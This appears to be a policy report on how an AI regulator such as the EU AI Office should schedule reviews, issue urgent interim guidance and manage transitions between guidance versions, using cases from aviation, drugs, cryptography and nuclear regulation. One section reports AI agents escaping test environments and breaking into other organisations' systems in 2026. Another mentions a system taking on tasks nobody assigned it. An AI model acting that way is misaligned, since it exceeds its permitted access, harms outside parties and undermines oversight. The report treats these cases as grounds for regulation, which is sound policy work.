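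Finally, the regulator should publish a record of every change between the draft and the final text, noting who requested it and whether it made the requirement stricter or looser. Suppose the record shows 20 changes, 17 of them requested by developers and 15 of them loosening a requirement. Outside reviewers would know to examine those 15 first, and developers would know in advance to expect that scrutiny. The pattern wouldn't prove regulatory capture, because the draft may have been too strict.

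## Setting a review calendar and a separate track for urgent changes

Even a well-run consultation takes months, so a regulator also has to decide when to start one. Waiting for complaints lets developers choose the timing, while reopening the text whenever AI advances means they never get to use one version for long. A published review calendar can avoid both problems, but only if there is a separate process for real emergencies.

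### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) coined the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the regulator commits in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and someone systematically gathers new evidence for that review. The regulator can commit to a review on a set date or after an event, such as an accident.

The researchers searched for American examples, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and listed 32 initiatives. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that these had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review regulations every two, three or five years. Some of the rest changed regulations without gathering fresh evidence, and others gathered evidence without changing regulations. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series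 of studies of how its regulations had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

Only five programmes had both features. They covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and may have missed some, but planned adaptation was clearly rare.

Agencies had reasonable grounds for avoiding planned adaptation. Officials found it hard to justify enforcing a requirement that might soon disappear, and they worried that changing course would look weak. Some said they had no money to re-examine old decisions. McCray and colleagues also speculated that companies would prefer a poorly conceived rule to a changing one, which fits what Parrillo's interviewees told him. When agencies did use planned adaptation, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it.

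The main advantage of a review calendar is that it gives people a reason to produce evidence. Few funders will support research on a question that the regulator treats as closed. An independent evaluator is more likely to build a harder test of models' dangerous biological knowledge if it knows that the AI Office will choose a new test next spring.

A review also needs a clear purpose. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing regulations, but progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. They distinguish between reviewing rules to keep them relevant, to improve them, and to learn from them. For an AI test, a review might ask whether anyone still needs it, whether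 it could work better, and what it can teach the regulator about writing the next one. Developers can help a lot in working out how to improve a test, but they have an obvious interest in whether it is still needed.

### Five-year reviews of air quality standards

The most developed example in the survey is the EPA's limits on six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to review each limit every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists first summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after that check.

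The EPA fell behind the five-year schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It revised the limits on particles, the most important of the six pollutants, in 1987, 1997 and 2006, an interval of nearly ten years. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might have been adequate, given the pace of the science.

The reviews still changed policy. The first particle limits covered all airborne particles, including visible black smoke. Studies then linked the harm more closely to small particles, so the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added limits for those under 2.5. Congress had funded much of the later research through a ten-year programme meant to inform the coming reviews. Across the six pollutants, the EPA relaxed some limits and tightened others. A process that only responded to industry's requests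 would probably not have produced the same mixture.

A calendar doesn't keep politics out, however. In December 2020 the EPA completed a review and left the limits on fine particles unchanged. Six months later, under a new president, it reopened the review, and in 2024 it cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

Missed deadlines had a remedy because a statute set the deadline and people could sue to enforce it. A review date that exists only in guidance would be easier to ignore. Regular reviews also depend on funding. Scientists used to review American nutrition standards about every five years, but the programme lost its core funding in 1995 and then had to find sponsors for each review.

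### The stable platform

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) made nearly the opposite kind of promise. Thousands of European companies had switched to its international standards in 2005, at considerable expense, and asked for time to get used to them. In July 2006 the board announced that it would not require companies to apply new standards or major amendments before 1 January 2009. It called this period a "stable platform".

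The board kept working in the meantime. In November 2006, for example, it published a new standard on business segments that companies did not have to use for more than two years. Companies could adopt new standards early, and minor corrections and interpretations continued. One drawback was that several large changes became mandatory on the same day in 2009.

The emergency amendment of October 2008 came during the protected period. It arguably complied with the wording of the promise, because banks could choose whether to use it. But it made accounts harder to compare, and the promise of stability was partly meant to keep them comparable. A regulator that adopts a similar period should therefore rule out optional relaxations as well as new burdens. Nobody seems to have measured whether the stable platform improved compliance.

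An AI regulator can commit to fixed times for reviewing the evidence (planned adaptation) and fixed times when changes can take effect (a stable platform).

### What the AI texts promise now

The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but the Act itself sets no interval. This requirement is about as loose as the Commission's promise to review its guidelines when necessary.

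Signatories of the Code accept much firmer deadlines for their own documents. They must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and it sets a schedule for the state too. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check. Only the legislature can act on the recommendation,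 so California, like the highway safety agency, could easily end up with well-researched reports and an unchanged law.

The AI Office already gathers some of the evidence that a scheduled review would need. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which the Forum discussed in November 2026. The Commission has also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who can alert the Office to systemic risks. But there is no commitment to reconsider specific requirements on a set date in light of what the Forum and the panel find.

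### How fast the evidence goes out of date

A five-year review cycle would be too slow for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that these "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which largely involve software.

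If that pace held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Months | What takes this long | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A change of test method, under the four grades suggested earlier | 2.2 times |
| 6 | The longest usual gap between reports on a top model under the Code | 3.2 times |
| 9 | A new duty, under the same four grades | 5.7 times |
| 12 | One yearly review under SB 53 | 10 times |
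| 24 | Two yearly reviews | 102 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons were much less certain. A 10% error in either direction would put growth at between 8 and 13 times over one year, and between 67 and 170 times over two.

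It is more doubtful whether those tasks represent ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

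Regulators can choose a review interval without settling this dispute. Even if horizons on real work doubled only once a year, a test written two years ago could easily have stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

### Frequent review without frequent change

Fast progress is a reason to check often whether guidance still works, but a much weaker reason to change it often. A tenfold longer time horizon might make a test of cyber skills useless, but it is no reason to change the requirement to use an independent evaluator. Reviewing a requirement and keeping it creates almost no work for developers, whereas each change can make them rebuild their tests. In the earlier example, where the guidance was revised every 16 weeks, their tests matched the current text only a quarter of the time.

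If a test is equally likely to stop working at any time, the failure will go unnoticed for, on average, half the interval between reviews. That is six months with yearly reviews, in which METR's time horizons would triple, and six weeks with quarterly reviews, in which they would grow by about a third.

The regulator could run a short check every three months and make most changes once a year. In the quarterly check, an outside body would look at test scores, incident reports and new research, and publish a list of requirements that seem to have stopped working. Once a year, the regulator would decide whether to keep, clarify or change each requirement on the list. Changes to methods and duties would take effect on a fixed date, perhaps 1 March, and the regulator would promise not to apply any others before the following March, except through the urgent track. A developer starting a nine-month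 project in March would know that the requirements would probably stay the same until the project finished.

A faulty requirement might stay in force for months after the outside body lists it, until the next March date. The regulator can reduce the harm by telling developers at once that a test has become uninformative and that a good score will no longer count as reassurance. Developers wouldn't have to replace the test immediately.

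The people who assess the evidence should be separate from those who decide what to do about it. All five programmes in the survey were organised this way. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, and critics accused the FAA, among others, of resisting the board's recommendations on the problem. By the time of the survey, the board had made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them.

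The Commission's scientific panel could take on the NTSB's role, though it is less independent because it discusses its topics with the AI Office and relies on the Office for access. Publishing its quarterly list without the Office's approval would make it more independent. It would also partly remedy missed deadlines, because everyone would see which listed requirements the Office had failed to reconsider.

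A review date can itself unsettle developers, who may postpone spending in the months before it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* advises agencies to count the costs of regulatory change in any review. Regulators can reduce these costs by announcing early which requirements are not under consideration. If the January list names only two tests out of 30 requirements, developers can keep investing in meeting the other 28.

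If four people spent three weeks on each quarterly check, the checks would take 48 person-weeks a year, or about one full-time job. That is manageable even for the AI Office, whose AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### When to use the urgent track

Some problems can't wait until March, and a regulator with no lawful way to act quickly will probably resort to speeches and phone calls.

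American workplace safety law offers a useful model. It lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without prior public comment if workers face a "grave danger" and need the standard to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to issue within six months.

To change AI guidance through the urgent track, the regulator should have to show that serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, and that the current text either fails to prevent that harm or contributes to it. The evidence should be concrete, such as an incident or a test result that an outsider has reproduced. The change should also be one that developers can make within days or weeks. Embarrassing headlines, pressure from ministers and general worry about the speed of AI progress wouldn't qualify.

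The result would be interim guidance, an urgent text that the regulator issues before consulting anyone and that has a fixed expiry date.

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The interim text applies, with its evidence and expiry date. It also counts as the draft of a permanent text, and comments open |
| 30 | The regulator publishes what it knows about whether the measure works |
| 60 | Comments close |
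| 180 | The text lapses, unless a final version has replaced it or the regulator has extended it because it creates a new duty |
| 270 | An extended text lapses |

The regulator could extend the text only once, and couldn't reissue it in similar words without new evidence. The nine-month limit matches the time suggested earlier for creating a new duty.

Ordinary guidance shouldn't lapse like this, because developers build to it and need it to last, but they know from the first day that interim guidance is temporary. Developers should also be free to meet interim guidance with another method if they can show that it works at least as well, since nobody had a chance to point out flaws in the regulator's method beforehand.

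If interim guidance relaxed a requirement, the stricter version returns when the guidance expires. If it added a precaution, the precaution ends, but the legal duty behind it remains. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer would still have to mitigate a systemic risk after interim guidance on it had expired.

### Antibody tests in spring 2020

The FDA faced an emergency of this kind early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hardly anyone could tell how far the virus had spread. On 16 March 2020, without first seeking public comment, it published guidance that let companies sell antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection, before it had reviewed them. A company had to check its test's accuracy, notify the FDA and state in the test reports that the agency hadn't reviewed the test.

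More than a hundred tests reached the market within weeks. Some were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved them. On 4 May, 49 days after the March policy, the agency told commercial manufacturers to submit their accuracy data within ten working days and said how accurate it expected tests to be. Two FDA officials later wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the March policy had been flawed.

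The policy would probably have passed the threshold above, since the need was urgent and the ordinary process was holding up tests. An expiry date wouldn't have helped much, because the FDA corrected the policy long before 180 days were up. The 30-day report might have brought the correction forward by two or three weeks. The FDA's more important mistake was to stop requiring accuracy data when it removed the delay. It could have let companies start selling at once and still required them to submit their data within ten days.

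An AI regulator might also need to relax a requirement urgently, for instance if a mandatory test turned out to leak dangerous information. It could suspend the test the same day and ask each developer to report what it would do instead. The urgency would justify skipping prior approval, but the regulator should still require evidence.

### Emergency airworthiness directives

Aviation regulators more often use urgent rules to tighten requirements. An airworthiness directive orders the owners of a type of aircraft to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA normally publishes a draft and takes comments, but when the danger is immediate it sends an emergency directive directly to the owners and operators. The directive binds them on receipt, and the FAA invites comments afterwards.

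A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive, which it called an interim measure, giving airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, before Boeing had finished changing the software, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

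The directive arrived quickly and reached the right people, but it was too weak. It may also have made the problem look under control, reducing the pressure to complete the permanent fix. A six-month expiry wouldn't have prevented the second crash, which came after four months. A public report after 30 days might have done more if the FAA had been required to include an estimate of the remaining risk.

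Airworthiness directives stay in force until the FAA replaces or withdraws them. That approach suits a cracked aircraft part, which stays dangerous until it is replaced, better than it suits AI, where a precaution written for this year's models may be pointless or inadequate for next year's. Directives are also legally binding and usually address a known defect in a specific product. An AI regulator will often know less about the cause of an incident, so its urgent guidance is more likely to need correcting.

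The AI Office could easily copy the FAA's practice of contacting operators directly. The FAA also lets operators propose another way to achieve the same level of safety, which is similar to the freedom suggested above for interim guidance.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers, so the incidents tested how quickly it could respond.

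On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October.

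On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control and whether people can still monitor what models do. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel then contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result.

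According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December and could open them that month or delay them until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission doesn't seem to have issued any new guidance on containing models during tests. It treated the incidents as an enforcement matter, which let it collect evidence first, and the panel's part in this looks a lot like the NTSB's work after a crash. But the special meeting came more than two months after the disclosures, and other developers learned what the Office cared about mainly from speeches and news reports. For example, Virkkunen told the panel that an earlier round of requests had included a question about whether models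 run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer could reasonably conclude that the Office now expects such environments, although no guidance had defined them.

The incidents would probably have justified interim guidance, because the harm had already happened and developers were running similar tests all the time. The Office could have published a short text on 14 August, asking developers to confirm before each test of a model's hacking skills that the model could not reach outside systems, and to have someone watching who could stop the test. The Office would have reported on the first results in mid-September, and the text would have lapsed on 10 February 2027 unless the Office confirmed or extended it. If the Office had instead published the text as an ordinary draft on 14 August, it would have applied from mid-December at the earliest.

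The legal basis is the main difficulty. The AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Interim guidance couldn't settle this, but the Office could have used it to tell every developer how it reads the exemption, months before it might have to defend that reading in a case against one of them.

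If the Office publishes a new text during an investigation, the company under investigation could also argue that new guidance would not have been needed if the duty had already been clear in July. The Office should therefore say in the interim text whether it is explaining an existing duty or asking for something extra, and apply anything extra only to later tests.

Some politicians thought the whole response was too slow. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-changing developments. An urgent track would address part of that complaint, but a unit of 40 people would still have to write the text, answer the comments and run the investigations.

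### Urgent texts that become permanent

An urgent track most often fails because nobody returns to the text once the emergency has passed. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined regulations that agencies had issued without first publishing a draft. Agencies had invited comments afterwards on 77 major regulations in its sample. For 26 of them, the agencies received comments but never replied or issued a follow-up regulation.

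Agencies have little reason to revisit an urgent change. It already does what they wanted, and answering comments takes staff away from the next problem. Companies may also stop objecting because they have already paid to comply.

Temporary guidance works better when it expires on a set date than when it expires at the end of an emergency. The FDA wrote much of its Covid-19 guidance to last as long as the public health emergency, which the government kept renewing until May 2023. The agency then kept many of the documents in effect for another 180 days and revised others to continue. Some of the guidance was probably worth keeping, but companies had spent three years unable to tell how long it would last. In AI, an emergency might never end, because each new model can look like a new emergency.

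A fixed expiry date forces a decision, but not always a good one. In June 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19. It couldn't finish the permanent version in six months, and in December it withdrew nearly all of the emergency standard as a new wave of infections began. The withdrawal kept a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect, but it also removed a protection that OSHA still thought necessary. The single extension to 270 days is meant for such cases. The regulator can also reduce the risk of a gap by assigning staff to the permanent text on the day it publishes the interim one.

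A regulator can also overuse the urgent track. If it issued four interim texts a year and each lasted six months, an average of two would be in force at any time, and its promise to change guidance on one date a year would mean little. The regulator should publish a running list of its interim texts, showing when each expires and what happened to earlier ones. If it confirms nearly all interim texts without changes, it is probably using the urgent track to avoid consultation. If it lets most of them lapse, its threshold for an emergency is probably too low.

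## Moving developers from the old version to the new one

When a regulator publishes a new version of its guidance, developers still have models, contracts and test results based on the old one. The regulator has to decide how long the old version remains valid, and for what purposes.

### Version numbers and an archive

Every version should carry a number, a publication date and an effective date, and the regulator should keep earlier versions online. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of this for its guidance on testing encryption products. In its public log for 4 December 2017, NIST listed three new pieces of guidance by number and noted what had changed in the updated ones.

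The European Commission's guidelines have a document number but no version number, so readers could easily confuse a second edition with the first. Stray dates from Mayer Brown created doubt about which edition was meant even when there was only one.

With an archive, a developer can prove which version of the guidance it followed when it ran a test. But it still can't tell which version governs a model it tested in February and released in April.

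### A fixed application date

The regulator can make clear which version applies to a model by tying the start date to an event, as in "This version applies to models released on or after 1 March." Release is a better event than the start of testing because outsiders can see it, but a developer can rush a model out in February to stay under the old version.

NIST set a particularly strict deadline for retiring older methods of key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. According to its *Archived Notices*, NIST confirmed on 20 December 2017 that these methods would lose approval on 31 December. Suppliers still waiting for approval had to submit an updated version, and products already approved with the older methods lost their active status. Suppliers had more than 11 days' warning, because the schedule had been public for some time.

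Two months earlier, NIST had made the opposite choice about a related standard. It announced that it would not enforce the standard until a revision already under way was complete, because widely used software relied on methods that the standard left out. An AI regulator should do the same when it knows that a requirement is about to change, so that developers don't have to pay for two changes in a row.

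### Accepting either version for a time

A regulator can also let developers choose between the old and new versions during the transition. NIST did this when it replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3, two versions of a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data in US and Canadian government systems. A laboratory tests each module, and a joint US-Canadian programme then issues a certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* sets out the schedule.

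| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves 140-3 |
| 22 September 2019 | 140-3 takes effect |
| 22 September 2020 | The programme starts accepting modules tested against 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | It stops accepting new modules under 140-2, unless the supplier hired a laboratory before 15 June and got an extension |
| 1 April 2022 | It stops accepting those too |
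| 21 or 22 September 2026 | All remaining 140-2 certificates move to a "historical" list |

NIST gives both dates for the last step, so 21 September was probably the last day the old certificates were active. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) also gives the 21st.

Suppliers could use either FIPS 140-2 or FIPS 140-3 for a year, or about 18 months with an extension, which protected those halfway through testing. But the move took seven and a half years, even though the new version made few major technical changes. NIST released its implementation guidance for FIPS 140-3 only the day before it began accepting modules. It also warned that the queue for FIPS 140-2 would grow because the same staff had to prepare for FIPS 140-3. A 40-person unit at the AI Office would face the same staffing problem.

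A long transition period doesn't help if developers depend on someone else who isn't ready. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes such a case. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added methods designed to resist quantum computers. Its certificate followed about 19 months later. Hurst warns that companies that buy products containing OpenSSL can face "a deadline and no way to meet it", because they must then wait for their suppliers to adopt the certified version.

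In AI, outside evaluators would probably be the bottleneck. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that this field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Suppose five developers each have three models on the market, and a revision requires new outside tests for all 15. If there are three evaluators and each needs six weeks per model, the last results will arrive after 30 weeks. If the transition period is 13 weeks, they will finish only six models in time.

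The regulator could instead apply the new tests only to new releases at first. At 15 releases a year, about four models would come out in those 13 weeks, which the evaluators could manage. The company in the earlier example, which needed 12 weeks to rebuild its own tests, would also have just enough time.

If a regulator accepts either version, developers may run both sets of tests and report only the better results. Each developer should therefore have to choose one version for the whole model and tell the regulator which one before testing begins.

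### Legacy clauses and the nuclear backfit rule

A legacy clause goes further and lets models or work begun under the old version stay under that version after the new one applies. If the clause is generous enough, it can also make developers more willing to invest, because it protects money they have already spent.

NIST's historical list works like a legacy clause. NIST tells federal agencies not to buy modules on the list, but lets them weigh the risk and decide whether to keep using those they already have. This protects the buyer's existing system but not the supplier's future sales. Under a policy that took effect in February 2017, certificates also move to the list after five years, even if the standard has not changed. Buyers still had a choice after the switch, since NIST's search page listed 771 active certificates in late November 2026.

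The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must justify applying a new requirement to a plant it has already approved. A binding regulation, 10 CFR 50.109, limits when the NRC can "backfit" such a plant, which means requiring changes to its equipment, design, procedures or organisation. The version in the eCFR, the government's online copy, is titled *§ 50.109 Backfitting*. It was current in July 2026 and goes back to 1988, with amendments as recent as 2024. The rule covers new or changed staff interpretations as well as new regulations, so the NRC can't avoid it by putting a new demand into guidance.

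| Reason for the change | Must the benefits justify the cost? | What the NRC has to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A substantial increase in protection | Yes | A full analysis for the decision |
| Compliance with the licence, existing regulations or orders, or the plant's own written commitments | No | An evaluation with reasons |
| Adequate protection of the public, including a new definition of "adequate" | No | An evaluation with reasons |

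For the first kind of change, the NRC considers the cost of shutting the plant down or delaying construction. It also asks whether extra complexity could make the plant less safe, and how the work fits with other changes under way. If a change under either exception is urgent, the NRC can act at once and write the evaluation afterwards. If there are several ways to comply or to reach adequate protection, the plant can normally choose among them.

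The exceptions leave the NRC a lot of freedom, because it also decides what counts as adequate. It might be tempted to avoid the cost test by presenting a new interpretation as something the licence had always required. The requirement to give written reasons partly guards against this.

The cost test doesn't cover changes imposed before 21 October 1985. That was too late for most of the plants whose costs rose so sharply, so their history is weak evidence of whether the test works. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to further raise the threshold for changes during construction by no longer using "increased standardization" as a reason to change certified designs.

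An AI regulator could copy the structure of the backfit rule, but the cost test would exempt many old models from new tests because developers often replace models sooner than reactors, which run for decades. Suppose applying a new test to an old model costs $2 million and prevents expected harm worth $100,000 for each month the model stays in use. The test is worth its cost only if the model will stay in use for more than 20 months. If a developer seeks an exemption because its model has a short remaining life, the regulator should require it to commit to a retirement date.

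The exception for adequate protection is the most useful part to copy. If a revision fixes a test that failed to detect when a model gives serious help with biological weapons, developers should have to run the new test on older models regardless of cost. The regulator should say in the notice which requirements fall under this exception, so that developers don't first learn of it during an investigation.

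### Older models in the European Union

The AI Act has a legacy clause for general-purpose models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models have had to comply since August 2025.

The Commission's guidelines also say that a provider doesn't have to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" something, if the provider can't undo what it did in the past, if some information about the training data is missing, or if getting that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content.

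These documents concern training data, so the concession seems to help mainly with the copyright and transparency duties. It probably won't excuse a provider from assessing an old model's risks after August 2027, since the provider can run a new cyber test without knowing everything in the model's training data.

This clause eases developers into a new law. A revision of guidance usually changes only part of what they already do, so two years would be too long for most revisions. The fixed end date is still worth copying, because the clause will expire no matter how often a developer updates the model.

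### When an updated model is still the same model

A legacy clause for "existing models" depends on what counts as one, and developers now update models all the time. The Commission defines a model broadly, to include everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run, so developers cannot escape continuing duties by renaming an update.

The same definition has the opposite effect in a legacy clause. The guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a developer could release a model in July 2025, train it much further in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that started a new pre-training run in 2026 would have to comply as soon as it released a similar model.

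High-risk systems, by contrast, lose their exemption under the Act if their design changes significantly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard such a line is to draw. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. One of the paper's examples is a tool that ranks job applicants. The company might retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The supplier might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these could change the tool's risks, even though lowering the score changes neither its code nor its training data.

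Regulators can compare a changed high-risk system with the one that passed the original assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline. An AI regulator could create one from the developer's last full risk assessment and use it to decide when a legacy clause stops applying.

| Change to the model | Same model under the Commission's guidelines? | Suggested treatment under a legacy clause |
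| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix with no effect on test scores | Yes | Keeps the old version |
| Regular retraining on fresh data | Yes | Keeps the old version until scores differ clearly from the last full assessment |
| New tools that let it act without supervision | Probably | New version for every test the tools could affect |
| Further training that makes it much better at a dangerous task | Yes | New version |
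| New large pre-training run | No | New version |

Each updated model has to be compared with the model that last had a full assessment, rather than with the previous update. Suppose the clause allows a rise of up to five points on a cyber test, and the developer's monthly updates each add two points. If each update were compared only with the one before, none would break the limit, but the model would score 24 points higher after a year. If each were compared with the last fully assessed model, the third update would bring the rise to six points and the model would lose the clause's protection.

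Tools belong in the table because a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. CERRE describes a provider adding planning and the use of outside software to a general-purpose system, which then starts to carry out tasks nobody assigned to it. Testing the original chatbot wouldn't reveal much about that risk.

### Incumbents and dangerous models

Critics can fairly object that legacy clauses favor companies that entered the market first. Under the AI Act, a company with a model on the market in July 2025 got two years to bring it into compliance, while a newcomer that released its first model that September got no such period. The European Commission tried to reduce this disadvantage by promising particular consideration for providers that had never released a model with systemic risk before, so that they could launch on time. But it didn't say what this would involve,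 so a newcomer couldn't count on it when planning.

NIST's approach deals with the problem more directly, since suppliers can't rely on old certificates to win new government business. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep serving existing customers with an old model but require the new tests before it signs up new customers. Developers sell access to their models online, so they could apply this cut-off quite easily.

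The other half of the objection is that a legacy clause keeps dangerous models under tests the regulator knows are inadequate. Older models are usually less capable than new ones, which reduces the danger, but people may find new ways around their safeguards or connect them to better tools. A legacy clause matters less for models whose weights are public, because the developer can no longer change other people's copies.

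To preserve the work developers have already done while still checking for danger, the regulator could include a legacy clause that lets them keep an old model's existing documentation, outside evaluator and schedule, but requires one run of the new test within 60 days. If the result were no worse than before, the developer wouldn't have to do anything else. If it showed a serious danger, the legacy clause would end for that risk, and the developer would have to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The legal duty to manage systemic risk would remain either way, because guidance can't suspend the Act.

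For most revisions, the clause should last until the next yearly application date. If the new version applies from 1 March 2028, old models would move to it by 1 March 2029, when another version might take effect. The regulator would then supervise at most two versions at once. Physical security for model weights could justify a longer clause because it takes longer to rebuild.

### Protecting those who complied in good faith

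A legacy clause covers what a developer does after a revision, but the developer may also worry about what it did before, particularly if the regulator changed the text to correct its own misreading of the law. American wage laws protect employers that relied on an official interpretation. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about safety but exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

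The AI Act doesn't seem to give developers a comparable defence for following the guidelines. The Commission could announce that it won't seek fines for conduct that followed the version in force at the time. EU courts would probably hold the Commission to this announcement, because it would concern the Commission's own power to fine.

Such a promise could protect a developer that knew the old test was missing something. For example, a developer's own researchers might find that the recommended test of biological knowledge overlooks a dangerous skill. The protection should therefore end once a developer has clear evidence of a danger that the recommended method misses, unless it reports the problem promptly.

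The promise should also cover only developers that followed the old text. The backfit rule makes the same distinction, since a nuclear plant that never met the terms of its licence can't use the cost test to avoid meeting them now.

### Individual departures

Even a good transition will fit some developers badly. The regulator can grant such a developer a departure, which lets it meet the duty in a way the guidance doesn't describe.

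American voting machines needed exceptions during the move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. The federal commission that certifies the machines required them to contain an encryption module with an active certificate. Manufacturers could start work with an active module, but it could move to the historical list before the commission finished testing the machine. They couldn't renew a 140-2 certificate, and replacing the module halfway through would have been slow and expensive.

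Three months before the switch, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) set up a process for manufacturers that want to use a historical module. They must explain in writing why they want to use it and which alternatives they considered, show that the encryption still meets current standards and, where relevant, submit a plan for moving to 140-3. A laboratory makes a recommendation, and the commission decides each case in coordination with NIST. From 1 January 2027, the commission will not accept new applications with historical modules.

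This has a clear closing date, but the commission promises to tell only the manufacturer and the laboratory what it decided. A competitor with the same problem may never learn that a departure was possible.

Parrillo's "principled flexibility" would fix that, because the agency publishes its reasons for each departure and then allows the same departure in similar cases. These explanations build up into precedent, which makes favouritism harder to hide and helps companies predict what the agency will accept. The written reasons also limit how far others can stretch an exception.

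Suppose the guidance recommends a study with human volunteers, and a developer asks to use an automated test instead, showing that the two gave the same result for its last three models. The AI Office could agree and publish its reason: "The automated test may replace the volunteer study where both have agreed on at least three earlier models." Any other developer with similar evidence could then use the same exception. A developer that had already paid for a volunteer study would get nothing back, because the exception would apply only to later cases.

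Parrillo warns that evaluating every request to depart from guidance takes time and money, and that granting one invites more. Many agencies also require a senior official to approve each departure, but senior officials have little time and know less about the technical details. An agency may end up refusing every request because that is easier.

The staff time needed depends heavily on how many requests are alike. If five developers each make four requests a year and each request takes three person-weeks to evaluate, the total is 60 person-weeks, more than the 48 estimated earlier for the quarterly checks. But if the 20 requests are of only five kinds, and each repeat takes half a person-week, the total falls to 22.5. The AI Office could reserve senior approval for the first request of each kind.

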